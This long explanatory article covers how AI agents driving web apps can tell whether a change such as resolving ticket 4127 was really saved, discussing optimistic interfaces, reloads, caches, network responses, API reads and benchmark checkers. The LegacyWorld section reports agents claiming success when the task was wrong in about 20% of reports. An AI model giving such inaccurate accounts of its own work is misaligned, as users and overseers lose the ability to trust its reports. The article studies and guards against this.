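A temporary identifier may later change. ServiceNow's *Offline record reconciliation* explains how this works in the mobile app of ServiceNow, which makes software for help desks and other business services:

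1. A user creates a record offline.
2. The app gives it a temporary identifier and a yellow marker.
3. When the device reconnects, the server creates the record and assigns a permanent identifier.
4. The permanent identifier replaces the temporary one on the device.

An agent that copied the temporary identifier into its final report could give the user a reference that doesn't work. The yellow marker would warn an agent that knew what the color meant.

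The server may have a record even if its identifier in the app never changes, though. In Atlassian's *Sync two ID problem*, Trello's developers say they tried replacing local identifiers after syncing, but this was slow and fragile. They decided to use only local identifiers inside the app and translate them whenever it communicates with the server.

Displayed times have the same weakness. An app can ask Firestore to record when the server saves a change, but it needs something to display until the server responds. Firebase's *SnapshotOptions interface* offers three choices: an estimate from the device's clock, the previous time, or no value, which is the default. If the app uses the estimate, "Resolved at 10:42" could appear before the server has received the change. If it uses the default, a time that appears in an empty field is fairly good evidence that the server has responded.

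Even a real number from the server may cover only part of the task, such as a refund request that nobody has approved yet.

### What the page's structure can add

Web pages can contain information for screen readers that isn't visible in a screenshot. Developers add this information to parts of a page using attributes defined in *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2*, a standard from the web standards organization W3C.

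The attribute *aria-busy* does not reliably show an agent whether the server has saved a change. MDN's *aria-busy* defines it as a sign that part of the page is changing, so a screen reader may wait before announcing the update. The standard's wording, reproduced in DigitalA11Y's *WAI-ARIA*, allows developers to set it to true before the first of several changes and to false after the last. These are changes to the page's content, and they may be finished long before the server answers. On ticket 4127, *aria-busy* could be true for a few milliseconds while the page drew the green badge and false for the ten seconds before the refusal.

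The *aria-busy* attribute would be a useful sign of a pending change if a developer kept it true until the server answered, but it is optional, so an agent can't rely on it. Screen readers also support it inconsistently. *aria-busy attribute*, a page of test results, gives them a support score of 14 out of 22, although the tests are four to six years old. An agent can read the attribute directly, without a screen reader, but developers have less reason to add it if many users won't benefit.

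Live regions are more promising. W3C's *Important Terms* (2014) describes them as parts of a page that may update outside the user's area of focus, such as a chat log or a stock ticker. Developers also use them for status messages and errors. An agent that can run JavaScript in the page could record every message that appears in these regions, including any that vanish between screenshots. This would help it notice errors, but a "Saved" message could still appear before the change is saved, as it could in a banner.

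Firestore has the information an agent needs. Each record that an app retrieves has a property called *hasPendingWrites*, which is true if the record includes local changes that the server hasn't committed. A second property, *fromCache*, shows whether the data came from the device's copy and might be out of date, according to Firebase's reference page. Together they give three useful results:

| *hasPendingWrites* | *fromCache* | What the record contains |
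|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | At least one change the server hasn't committed |
| False | True | No pending changes, but possibly old data |
| False | False | No pending changes, and up-to-date data from the server |

When both properties are false, the agent still has to look at the ticket's status. If it is "Resolved", that is the status stored on the server. If it is "Open", the server probably rejected the change, or someone has reopened the ticket.

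These properties are in the app's memory, so an agent normally can't see them unless the developer displays them on the page. Developers can easily display them misleadingly. Sample code from Google Cloud labels data "Server" whenever *hasPendingWrites* is false, although the data could come from an old copy on the device. Firestore also doesn't report changes to these properties unless the developer turns on *includeMetadataChanges*, so without that option a "Saving" label based on *hasPendingWrites* could stay on screen after the server has accepted the change.

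### An early precedent

In 1995, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center faced a similar problem with Bayou, a storage system for portable computers that were often offline. Bayou distinguished tentative changes, which the system might still reorder or revise, from committed changes, which were final. For each set of data, one computer, the primary, decided when changes became final.

The researchers built a program for booking meeting rooms on top of Bayou. A new reservation appeared immediately, but in gray while it was tentative. If it clashed with another booking, the system could move it to one of the alternative times the user had listed. People who shared a copy of the schedule could see each other's tentative reservations.

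Another Bayou program had a problem with temporary identifiers. It managed a shared list of academic papers and gave each paper a short key, such as "Jones95". If two people added different papers with the same key while offline, the system later changed one of the keys to something like "Jones95b". A user who had already put the key in a document had to remember to check whether it had changed.

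Bayou also let programs check whether a particular change was final, or read only committed data. A computer-use agent would be better off with Bayou's meeting room scheduler, which showed tentative reservations in gray, than with the many current applications that show pending and saved changes the same way.

### What developers can do

The cheapest improvement is to mark each pending change in text, next to the value it affects. The help desk could show "Resolved (saving)" on ticket 4127 as soon as the agent clicked Submit, and "Resolved" once the server accepted the change. This costs almost no speed, because the new value still appears immediately. In AgentUI's example, the fix would take only a few lines:

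```
const pending = optimistic?.status !== undefined;

<span data-status={canonical.status} data-pending={pending}>
    {pending ? `${optimistic.status} (saving)` : canonical.status}
</span>
```

Here *canonical* is the status last received from the server, and *optimistic* is the provisional one. If the server's reply were lost, the page would keep showing "(saving)", which is much less misleading than a plain "confirmed". Developers should also mark anything calculated from a pending value, such as the total in React's shopping cart example.

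The main drawback of labelling changes as pending or saved is clutter, which Atlassian was right to take seriously. A "like" button doesn't need a label, but for a ticket, a booking or a message to a customer, a short word shown for a second or two seems worth the clutter.

Failure notices should stay on screen until the user dismisses them, and should name the affected item and the change that failed. In TanStack's example, a new item that fails to save disappears by default, but developers can keep it on screen in red with a "Retry" button. A lasting notice can still be visible when a slow agent takes its next screenshot. An agent that has already stopped won't see it, but a person who opens the page later could if the application also stored the notice with the item.

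The server could return a receipt for a successful change, such as "Ticket 4127: Resolved, saved 10:42:17, revision 18". It should build the receipt from the stored record, not from the incoming request. If the server has only queued the change, the receipt should read "Received". If the change also triggers an email, the receipt should report the email's status on a separate line.

For payments and permanent deletions, the page can respond to the click at once but should wait for the server before showing the result. One of React's examples disables a button and changes it to "Submitting..." during the request, so the user can see that the click worked before the result is known. A record being deleted could stay in the list, marked "Deleting", until the server confirms that it's gone.

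Suppose someone makes 40 changes an hour on a phone and each request takes 1.5 seconds. If the interface waited for the server to confirm every change, the person would spend a minute of each hour waiting. If it waited only for payments and deletions, and two of the 40 changes were of those kinds, the wait would be three seconds.

Waiting for the server's answer would hardly slow an agent down. The agent usually needs several seconds to choose its next action, and most servers would have answered by then. The harness would still need to take a new screenshot after the answer arrived.

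Offline use is a stronger objection to waiting, because an app that waits for the server can't complete anything without a connection. A driver in a tunnel or an engineer in a basement needs to keep working, so the app should accept the change and label it "Saved on this device, not yet sent". Payments and permanent deletions are usually worth holding back even then, because a mistaken report about either can be hard to put right.

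## What reloading the page proves and what it can miss

Many applications don't mark unsaved changes clearly, but an agent can reload the page on almost any website. Reloading usually reveals whether the server has accepted a change, because a provisional value exists only in the page's memory, which the browser discards. The check is less reliable if the application also keeps a copy in the browser's storage. Seeing the old value after a reload also doesn't prove the change failed, because the server may still be processing it.

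### What happens during a reload

WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, sets out the browser's part of a reload in *Navigation and session history* and *Document lifecycle*. On the page for ticket 4127, a reload would go like this:

1. The browser checks whether the page has asked for a warning about unsaved changes, and may show a dialog.
2. It requests the page's address again, while the old page stays on screen.
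3. It unloads the old page, which normally discards the page's memory, stops its timers and cancels its unfinished requests.
4. The front end's code starts again from the beginning.
5. The front end asks the server for the ticket.
6. It draws the badge from the server's answer.

The green badge disappears at step 3, and the new one at step 6 shows what the server has stored. But an agent that takes a screenshot immediately after pressing the reload key may capture the old page, which is still on screen during step 2.

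### Reloading ticket 4127

If the agent had reloaded the page 11 seconds after clicking Submit, just after the refusal, it would have seen "Open" and known that the ticket wasn't resolved.

A reload after two seconds would also have shown "Open". That would have stopped the agent from reporting success too soon, but the server might still have been about to accept the change.

How much "Open" reveals depends on how many successful changes a read would already show at that point. Suppose again that the server refuses 2% of changes, and that a share *s* of the changes it will accept are already visible when the page reads the ticket. Then:

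```
P(refused | "Open" after reload) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − s))
```

| Accepted changes already visible (*s*) | Chance that "Open" means a refusal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Even when 90% of successful changes are already visible, an "Open" badge after a reload most likely means that the change succeeded but isn't showing yet. At any time, a "Resolved" badge is much stronger evidence of success than "Open" is of failure, as long as the value came from the server.

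### When the provisional value comes back

Some applications save their data in the browser so that the page appears quickly next time. TanStack's *persistQueryClient* describes tools that copy the whole cache to browser storage, at most once a second by default, and restore it when the page loads. By default, the library discards a stored copy after 24 hours. After restoring a copy, the page fetches the data from the server again unless the copy is "fresh enough".

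This can make a reload actively harmful. Suppose the help desk uses these tools and treats a ticket as fresh for five minutes:

- **0 seconds:** The agent clicks Submit and the badge turns green. The library soon copies the green value to browser storage.
- **2 seconds:** The agent reloads the page. The browser discards the code that was waiting to restore "Open" if the change failed.
- **3 seconds:** The new page restores "Resolved" from storage. The value counts as fresh, so the page doesn't ask the server for the ticket.
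- **10 seconds:** The server refuses the change, but the page that sent the request no longer exists.

The badge would now stay green for about five minutes, and possibly longer if nothing prompted another read. Without the reload, it would have returned to "Open" after ten seconds.

With TanStack Query's default settings, the new page would request the ticket immediately, because the library treats all data as out of date unless the developer sets a lifetime. The restored badge could still appear briefly before the server responded, so the agent should wait for that request to finish.

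By contrast, a newer tool from the same library saves data after each read from the server, so an optimistic value written directly to the cache normally disappears on reload, according to TanStack's *experimental_createQueryPersister*. TanStack warns developers about this because users could lose sight of their changes, but it's useful for an agent. The same documentation shows developers how to save the optimistic value too. They can also make the app read from the server after every restore, which would correct the green badge if the server was reachable.

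Unsent writes can also survive a reload. In one of TanStack's code examples, the page restores its saved data, resumes any writes that were waiting for a connection, and then reads everything again. If the application still can't reach the server, the restored badge could stay green while the write waits. Without such code, a reload would discard the waiting write, and the badge would correctly return to "Open".

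Other applications keep a full database on the user's device. *Outgrowing TanStack Query's Offline Persistence?*, from the makers of the local database RxDB, distinguishes such a database from a saved cache, which it calls a snapshot. Like Firestore, a local database can include unsent edits in query results, so it may return "Resolved" while the server still has "Open". Reloading the page would only read the same local data again.

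### When a saved change looks missing

A reload can also show an old value after the server has accepted a change. One cause is the browser's HTTP cache, which stores responses from servers. Grigorik explains in *Prevent unnecessary network requests with the HTTP Cache* that a server can let the browser reuse a response for up to a year without contacting the server again. Developers normally set periods that long only for files that never change, but a help desk might let the browser reuse a ticket's data for a minute.

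An ordinary reload doesn't necessarily bypass this cache. In *Reload, reloaded*, Toyoshima (2017) announced that Chrome would check only the main page with the server and load everything else normally, which made reloads up to 28% faster. A page's request for ticket data could therefore still get a stored answer. The reload button, F5 and re-entering the same address all worked this way, according to an earlier post, *location.reload() can take the same behavior* (Toyoshima, 2016).

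The HTTP cache contains only what servers have sent, so it wouldn't normally show a status that the server never had. But it could show "Open" after the server had resolved the ticket. http.dev's *HTTP Caching* lists two settings that make this more likely. One lets the browser show an old response while it fetches a new one in the background, so the first reload may show the old status and the second the correct one. The other lets the browser use an old response if the server returns an error, which could hide an outage from the agent.

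A service worker, a script that a site installs in the browser, can answer the page's requests itself, even after a reload. If it returns a server response stored before the change, a saved change may look missing. If the developer has programmed it to include unsent edits, the page may again show a value the server hasn't received.

Browsers may offer a reload that ignores caches, according to WHATWG. This helps with old HTTP responses, but it doesn't erase a front end's own saved data, such as TanStack's stored cache.

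The delay can also be on the server. Large applications often write to one main database and read from copies that lag behind it, by up to about seven seconds in the case from Apollo's forum. Successive reloads could reach different copies and show "Resolved" first and "Open" second, which looks exactly like a rollback.

Some systems prevent this with a **read-your-writes guarantee**, which means that after the server accepts a user's change, that user's later reads return the change or something newer. The system might send the user's reads to the main database for a while, or it might return a version number with each successful write and make later reads wait until the database copy they use has reached that version.

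The guarantee can depend on how the page keeps track of the user's writes. If the version number is kept only in the page's memory, a reload discards it and the next read may come from an old copy. A version number stored in a cookie would survive the reload. The guarantee also covers only writes that the server has accepted, so it wouldn't help with ticket 4127 during the first ten seconds.

### Going back is not reloading

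When an agent has just resolved a ticket and presses the browser's Back button to check the result in the list, the browser may restore the list from the **back/forward cache**, a snapshot of an earlier page that includes its JavaScript memory. According to web.dev, Google's site for web developers, the browser displays this snapshot without checking it against the server, even if the site instructs browsers to check its pages before reusing them.

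If the snapshot of the list was taken before the change, ticket 4127 would appear as "Open" whether or not the server had resolved it. If the agent went forward again to a snapshot of the ticket page, it could see the same green badge it saw earlier. web.dev gives the similar example of a shopper who updates a cart, goes back and sees the old contents.

*Had an issue with bfcache* (Copes, 2024) describes a counter whose value was stored on the server. After Copes increased it, went back to an earlier page and then forward again, Chrome showed an outdated number.

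Some browsers don't store a page in the back/forward cache while it has a request in progress, so the ticket page might not have this problem during the ten-second wait. A site could once keep its pages out of Chrome's back/forward cache by telling the browser not to store them at all. Copes notes in an update that this stopped being reliable in spring 2025, when Chrome began to include some of these pages.

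Inside a single-page application, which changes its screens without loading new pages, the Back button doesn't use this cache. The front end keeps running and can show values from its own memory, so going back is no better as a check.

### How a reload can do harm

**Reloading can cancel the change.** When the browser unloads a page, it normally cancels the page's unfinished requests. On ticket 4127, the request reached the server after a tenth of a second, so a reload at two seconds would probably come too late to stop it. But if the agent had attached a large file that took 20 seconds to upload, a reload could interrupt the upload. A reload between retries would prevent the remaining attempts.

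If the server has already received the whole request, it may keep processing it after the page reloads. The new page won't receive the response, so the agent may miss an error message describing what went wrong.

Developers can protect small requests with an option called *keepalive*, which Hirano (2018) announced for Chrome in *Intent to Ship*. A request with this option continues after the page closes. Browsers cancel ordinary requests, as Hirano explains elsewhere, so that closing a tab frees its resources. An agent usually can't tell from the screen which kind of request a page has sent.

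Reloading the page can discard unsaved input, such as a reply to another customer that the agent has half typed.

Reloading can raise a dialog, because a page can ask the browser to warn users who are about to leave. Browsers once let developers write the warning, but scam sites abused this, so browsers now show a generic message such as "Changes might not be saved", according to text/plain's *Web Platform Weirdness* (2023). The dialog appears only if the user has already interacted with the page.

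web.dev advises developers to turn the warning on only while a page has unsaved changes and to turn it off once they are saved. On a page that follows this advice, the warning probably means a change is still pending, so the agent should stay on the page and wait. If a page always shows the warning, the agent can't use it to tell whether a change has been saved.

It is more dangerous if the agent never sees the dialog, which can happen when automation software answers it. Under the HTML standard, the browser cancels the reload if the software dismisses the dialog. The old page then stays open with its green badge, and the agent may treat the ticket as freshly read from the server.

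An agent that can run JavaScript in the page can check for this by leaving a mark in the page's memory:

```
window.beforeReload = true       // before the reload

window.beforeReload              // afterwards: undefined if the page is new
```

If the value is still *true*, the browser hasn't replaced the page. The same test would reveal a page restored from the back/forward cache, but not whether a new page had loaded its data from browser storage.

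On some older websites, submitting a form loads the server's reply as a new page, and reloading that page sends the form again. WHATWG says browsers should ask for confirmation first, because the reload could repeat a purchase or a database change. An agent that sees this prompt should cancel and open the item's own address instead. A help desk that sends changes in the background, as most modern front ends do, doesn't have this problem.

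### When to reload, and what else to try

The best time to reload is after the page has received the server's response. An earlier reload can cancel the change or hide its outcome, so the agent can learn little from seeing "Open" afterward. If the page has a reliable "Saving" label, the agent can wait for it to disappear before reloading.

Without one, the agent has to allow enough time for everything that could make a successful change look missing:

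```
wait before trusting "Open" = longest time to settle
                            + longest delay between database copies
                            + longest time a cache may reuse old data
```

If the server takes ten seconds to answer, the delay between copies is seven seconds and nothing is cached, the wait would be 17 seconds. With the retry settings described earlier, a change could take 33 seconds to settle instead of ten, making the wait 40 seconds. An agent rarely knows these numbers, but waits this long mean that a two-second pause isn't enough on some sites. Both totals hold only if the server stops working when the page gives up.

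The agent can trust "Resolved" sooner, but only if it knows that the page read the ticket from the server. It can have the ticket read from the server again without reloading the original page.

| Method | What happens to the original page | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full reload | The browser discards it | Can cancel requests and lose input |
| Switching tabs inside the application | It keeps running | May show the same value from memory |
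| Opening the item's address in a new browser tab | It stays open in the old tab | Shares stored data with the old tab |
| Searching for the item | It usually keeps running | Search results may be old, incomplete or local |

Switching from the ticket to the application's "Customers" tab and back is the least disruptive check, but also the weakest. The front end keeps its state in memory, so the green badge may reappear even if the server never saved the change. Switching this way also doesn't normally trigger a leave-page warning, because the browser raises that event only for full page loads and closed browser tabs, according to makandra's *How to display an unsaved changes alert*.

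Opening the ticket's address in a new browser tab is usually better than reloading. The new tab starts with its own memory, while the old one can still receive the server's response and show an error. The agent also avoids losing typed text or resubmitting a form. But the two tabs share much of the browser's storage, so both could show wrong data from a cache or local database. And if the application pauses retries in inactive tabs, the agent should return to the old tab so that the change can finish.

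Entering the address in the original tab is riskier, because the browser may unload the page as it would for a reload. The browser may also keep the current page, because some applications put the item's name after a # sign in the address, and changing only that part doesn't load a new one.

Searching is most useful when the agent has created something and doesn't know its address. A search on the server can find a new ticket without relying on the page's copy of it. However, many applications search a separate index that takes time to update, and others search only the data already on the device. If the search runs on the server, finding the ticket is good evidence that it was saved, but failing to find it soon after it was created shows little. The agent should open the result and check its status, since the search might match the ticket's title whether or not the ticket was resolved.

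### A test with a fixed answer

A reload helps only if the agent knows exactly what it should find afterwards. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026), an article on rajiv.com, includes a small exercise that shows how to set this up. A script enters a note in a web form, saves it and checks the result. The author fixed the expected message, "Saved N001", and the expected record before building the form:

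```
{"records":[{"id":"N001","text":"Return the library book"}]}
```

The script has to find this record after saving and again after reloading the page. An extra record, a missing one, a different identifier or changed text counts as a failure. The author then broke the form in several ways to make sure the checks detected the faults.

| Version of the form | What the page shows | What the server has | Result |
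|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Saved N001" | N001 with the right text | Passes |
| Wrong record | "Saved N001" | N002 | Fails |
| No record | "Saved N001" | Nothing | Fails |
| Covered button | An overlay blocks Submit | N001, stored before the test began | Fails, because the click doesn't work |

An agent that trusted the message would have accepted the second and third versions. Checking the stored record isn't always enough either. In the fourth version, the right record was there before the script did anything, so a check of the data alone would pass even though nobody could use the form.

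Before clicking Submit on ticket 4127, the agent could write down three expectations: the ticket's number is 4127, its status is "Resolved", and it has exactly one new reply with the intended text. Checking for exactly one new reply would catch a duplicate as well as a missing one. The agent should also note the ticket's status beforehand, because if a colleague had already resolved it, the status check would pass even if the agent's own change had failed.

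The author acknowledges that the exercise's server keeps the notes in the memory of a single running program, so they survive a page reload but may not survive a server restart. A successful reload therefore shows that the server can return the record, but doesn't show that the record is stored durably. The server also runs on the same computer as the browser and has only one copy of the data, so the exercise doesn't test cases where a server is slow to reject a change or one copy of a database lags behind another.

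## Checking outside the page: network responses, APIs and second sessions

Reloading the page still relies on the same front end and browser. An agent with more access could check ticket 4127 in other ways, such as reading the server's response to its request or finding out whether the email reached the customer. The table compares six kinds of evidence and roughly how much effort each takes. Each kind can share some faults with the page, so both may be wrong at once.

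| Evidence | Access and cost | What it shows if it matches | Faults it can share with the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the write request | Tools for reading network traffic; a second or two | How the server answered | A server that reports success without saving; software that alters responses on the way |
| Separate read through an API | A key and a suitable tool; about a second | What the server returns for the record | Lagging database copies |
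| Fresh browser session | A second login; perhaps a minute | What a new reader sees | Mistakes in the front end's code; lagging copies |
| Another user's view or the recipient's inbox | A second account or someone's help; seconds to days | The change reached another person | For a colleague's view, the same as a fresh session; for an inbox, very few |
| Activity log | Usually a tab on the same site; one or two steps | Who changed what, and when | A log that the front end draws from its own memory |
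| Exported file or database row | An export button, or access to the database | The value in the file or row | An export that the front end builds from provisional data |

### Reading network traffic

The server's response is usually the earliest sign of a refusal, and it arrives even if the page never displays an error. Playwright's *Network & Mocking* describes two functions that Playwright, a popular tool for automating browsers, gives to AI agents. One lists the requests since the page loaded, and the other shows the details of a single request. For ticket 4127, the output might look like this, with the addresses shortened:

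```
browser_network_requests { filter: "tickets" }
    7. [GET]   /api/tickets/4127 => [200] OK
    8. [PATCH] /api/tickets/4127 => [422] Unprocessable Content

browser_network_request { index: 8, part: "response-body" }
    {"error": "Category is required"}
```

Request 8 contains the agent's change. PATCH is a common method for changing part of a record, and 422 means the server understood the request but couldn't process its contents. The agent can also read the request's body to check that the page sent the right status and reply.

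The 422 status would appear only after ten seconds, when the server answers. If the list contained no write request, the front end might be holding the change until a connection returned. But some applications send changes over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open, and those messages may not appear as separate requests.

An agent that writes scripts can wait for the response directly. One version of the setup that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra gives the model access to Playwright's page object, so the model could run this:

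```
const reply = page.waitForResponse(r =>
    r.url().includes("/tickets/4127") &&
    r.request().method() === "PATCH")

await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Submit" }).click()
console.log((await reply).status())      // 422, ten seconds later
```

The script starts listening before it clicks, so it can't miss a quick response.

Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* includes two similar functions, *list_network_requests* and *get_network_request*. According to Glama, a directory of tools for agents, the first covers only requests since the last navigation, so an agent should read the response before it reloads the page. Google also warns developers of browser extensions that some requests may be missing if Chrome's developer tools open after the page has loaded. It suggests reloading the page to capture them all, but a reload wouldn't recover the response to an earlier write. For a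 lasting record, Playwright's *Tracing* can save network activity and screenshots at every step.

The network log is no more reliable than the page if something alters the response before it reaches the browser. *WAREX* (2025), a framework for testing web agents, places a proxy between the browser and the server to decrypt the traffic and rewrite selected responses, leaving the server unchanged. The browser's log would contain the rewritten version, as it would with BreakingWeb's forged success responses. Playwright can also replace responses inside the browser, so a setting left over from a test could give both the page and the agent a false response.

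### What a success code means

Status codes from 200 to 299 indicate success, but IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry* defines success only to mean that the server "successfully received, understood, and accepted" the request, which does not necessarily mean that it saved the change.

A response with code 200 can carry an error in its body. This is normal for GraphQL, a widely used language for requesting and changing data through an API. According to GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP*, a server that returns any data should use a success code even if the response also includes errors, because HTTP has no code for partial success. Suppose the help desk treated the reply and the new status as two separate changes. It could then return this:

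```
200 OK
{
  "data":   { "addReply": { "id": 88 }, "resolveTicket": null },
  "errors": [ { "message": "Category is required",
                "path": ["resolveTicket"] } ]
}
```

The server saved the reply but didn't resolve the ticket, and an agent that read only the first line would miss the failure. *Execution Model*, from the hosting service WordPress VIP, tells developers to inspect the errors even when the response contains data, and says that a "success" field in the response to a write doesn't replace this check.

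A success code can also mislead an agent that is reading data. Salesforce's *Status Codes and Error Responses* explains that the company's GraphQL service returns status 200 even for an invalid record ID. An agent that mistyped the ticket's ID could get a success code but no ticket, and wrongly conclude that the ticket had disappeared.

Code 202 means that the server has accepted a request but hasn't finished processing it. The HTTP standard (IETF, 2022), quoted in *2××*, calls this response "intentionally noncommittal". The server might process such requests only once a day, and might still refuse this one then. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the first response should link to a status monitor, where the agent can check the request's progress. An agent that receives a 202 should follow that link and treat the change as provisional until the server has finished processing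 the request.

The HTTP standard recommends different status codes for pending and completed deletions. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) quotes the rule from an earlier version, which says a server should return 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet, and 200 or 204 if it has. Servers don't have to follow this recommendation, and one that queues a deletion and returns 200 looks the same as one that has carried it out.

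### Reading the record through an API

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes between the response channel, what the agent hears back, and the effect channel, what changes on the server. The paper recommends checking the effect with a separate read that changes nothing. The check returns true, false or unknown, with "unknown" for cases such as a database copy that may not have caught up. For ticket 4127, the check could compare the stored record with the expectations the agent wrote down before clicking Submit.

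A separate read that returns the new value is stronger evidence that a change was saved than a success response to the write. A server can return success after ignoring a field, queuing the job or repeating back what it received, but it is unlikely to return "Resolved" to a separate read unless that value is stored somewhere. The main exception is a ticket that a colleague had already resolved, because the read would match even if the agent's own change had failed.

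An API read doesn't use the front end's memory or the browser's storage, so a stale green badge on the page can't affect the result. The result can still be out of date if it comes from a database copy that lags behind the original.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested such reads in a simulator, using an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the simulator made 35% of calls time out after dispatch and showed 25% of changes only after a delay. An agent that repeated failed calls duplicated an action in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent that first read the stored state.

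A separate test suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. An agent that checked but never retried completed about 80% of its runs, compared with 58% for an agent that retried without checking. The tests were small (25 runs per setting in the main comparison), and the researchers wrote the checks by hand for two tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to real services.

A read verifies only the values it compares. The paper's formula for the customer task checks the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, so it would pass even if the customer had received the welcome message twice.

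### A fresh session, another user and the recipient

If the agent has no API access, it can open the ticket in a fresh browser session with separate storage. A second tab isn't enough, because tabs share cookies and storage, including in *Web$hell* (2026), a system that gives agents web access. Google's Chrome tool has an *--isolated* option that starts the browser with a temporary profile, which it deletes afterwards. The developer has to set this option at launch, and someone has to log in again, perhaps with a code from a phone.

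A fresh session shows what the server returns to a new page, but it can mislead if the agent uses the same account. Suppose the help desk saves unsent replies on the server as drafts. The new session would show the reply under ticket 4127 although nobody had sent it. A colleague's account would probably not show the draft, but an account without permission to see the ticket would show nothing even if the reply had been sent.

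*Verify by Doing* (2026) includes a rule for evaluators that distinguishes a draft from a delivered message. If the user asked only for a draft, the task is complete once the draft exists, and the agent must not send it just to pass the check.

The best evidence that the email reached the customer is the message in the customer's inbox, but an agent almost never has access to that inbox, and shouldn't. It may have access to a support team mailbox and could send a copy there, but the copy could arrive even if the customer's address was mistyped. Adding a recipient is also a change the user didn't ask for. A bounce notice or a reply from the customer is better evidence, though either can take hours or days. An empty inbox proves little at first, since the message may be delayed or in a spam folder.

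*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) found that successful agents checked both the setting they had changed and its effects in other apps. For instance, they looked at a caption preview after turning captions on and ran a test alert after setting up notifications. Looking at the preview is harmless, but running a test alert is an action in its own right. On a help desk, sending a test email to a real customer would be a poor way to check a change.

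### Activity logs, exports and database rows

Many help desks keep a history of each ticket, with entries such as "Agent changed status from Open to Resolved, 10:42". This history can show whether the agent or a colleague made a change, which the ticket's current status can't. It is usually one click away and needs no extra permission.

Some logs record that a user requested a change, whether or not the server later carried it out. Others update late, so an entry may be missing even though the change succeeded. The front end could also add an entry optimistically, and the agent should treat that entry like the green badge.

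An exported file is good evidence only if the server produces it from stored data. Some front ends build the file from records already in the browser. A spreadsheet exported from such a page during the ten-second wait would list ticket 4127 as "Resolved". If the network log shows no request to the server during the export, the file probably came from the page's own memory.

Reading a database row is the closest anyone can get to checking the confirmed state, but it doesn't cover effects elsewhere. *Work Agents* (2026) describes an AndroidWorld test where the evaluator reads the phone's text message database and checks the number and the content. The row shows that the phone recorded the right message, but not that the other person received it.

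### How evaluators read the stored state

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built checkers for 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks. Each checker reads the application's state through the most reliable route, such as a browser's debugging connection, a settings database or a saved file. In one example, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighboring spreadsheet cells but put both words in one. The screenshot looked almost right, but the workbook itself showed the mistake.

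Wei and colleagues compared the final checkers with human judgments of 120 runs. The checkers matched the human judgments on 113 runs, and an AI judge that used the agent's recorded steps and screenshots matched them on 95.

Reading the stored state can still produce a wrong verdict. In one task, an agent had to import three photos into the program darktable, tag them and rate them. It succeeded, and the screen showed the correct result, but the checker marked four of the ten criteria as failed because it looked for the tags in *library.db*, while darktable had stored their definitions in *data.db*.

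In 450 trial runs, the researchers traced 76 disagreements to mistakes in the checkers, and an automated repair process fixed 68 of them. A developer who gives an agent a database check should first test that check on records with known values.

OpenComputer's checks could also pass an agent that forgot to save its work. When the agent stops, the test software tries to save the work before running the checks, at least in applications where saving matters.

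A checker that reads a web page through the browser's debugging connection may also repeat the page's errors. If it read ticket 4127's status from the page's memory, it would find "Resolved" for ten seconds, as the agent did.

Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, tested agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in medical and office software. They recorded the relevant files, database rows or other state before and after each run and compared the two. This reveals unwanted changes as well as missing ones. They then combined the result with the agent's own report:

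- **Valid success:** the agent reported success and reached the goal.
- **Invalid success:** it reported success but left something wrong.
- **Valid failure:** it didn't finish, and did no damage.
- **Invalid failure:** it didn't finish, and left unwanted changes.

In one invalid success, an agent added a patient to a dental practice's records and returned a plausible summary. The database contained the insurance number 4212505, but the task specified 1234567890. This was an ordinary data error, not a rollback, but checking the saved row would catch either.

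The table shows the number of tasks in each category when agents followed instructions written by experts, converted from the published percentages.

| Agent | Valid success | Invalid success | Valid failure | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
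| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The six agents reported success 97 times, and 19 of those reports (about 20%) were wrong. Kimi K2.5 made 20 of the reports, and 8 of them were wrong. GPT-5.4 left no bad data behind, but it completed only one task, so a low error rate alone doesn't make an agent useful. Each agent attempted each task once, so small differences between agents mean little. All of the models are older than the current ones. The researchers also couldn't detect damage outside the files and records they monitored.

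LiveUIBench includes a case, described by Zhang and colleagues, in which an application acknowledged a change but saved the wrong value. A user asked for a wetland sensor's priority to be set to "medium". The interface acknowledged an update and displayed "Normal", which could easily be its word for medium. Separate reads of the record returned "low" after the update, after a refresh and after reopening the application. The right record was still there each time, so a check for its existence passed even though its priority was wrong.

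In LiveUIBench, the screen and the service records often didn't match. Of the 4,254 episodes that passed the checks on the display, 1,351 (32%) failed the checks on the underlying service. Another 2,305 episodes passed the service checks but failed the display checks. In one of these, an alarm app saved the user's settings but didn't correctly show which alarm was active. A database check alone therefore doesn't show that an application works for its user. AI agents had generated these apps, so commercial software would probably do better.

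### Which checks a deployed agent can use

Unlike an agent doing a task, an evaluator knows the correct final state, can take a complete snapshot before the run, and usually controls the whole machine. It can also discard the machine afterwards, so a clumsy check does no harm.

A deployed agent can normally use whatever the user's account offers on screen, such as the activity log, a search or an export. It can read network traffic if the developer has provided the tools, and it can use an API or a second session if someone has authorized it. Direct database access and comparisons of entire databases are mostly for evaluators, although a company could give its own agent a read-only view of a few fields. *Work Agents* points out that an agent can also inspect the resulting state during a task to see whether it needs to correct something.

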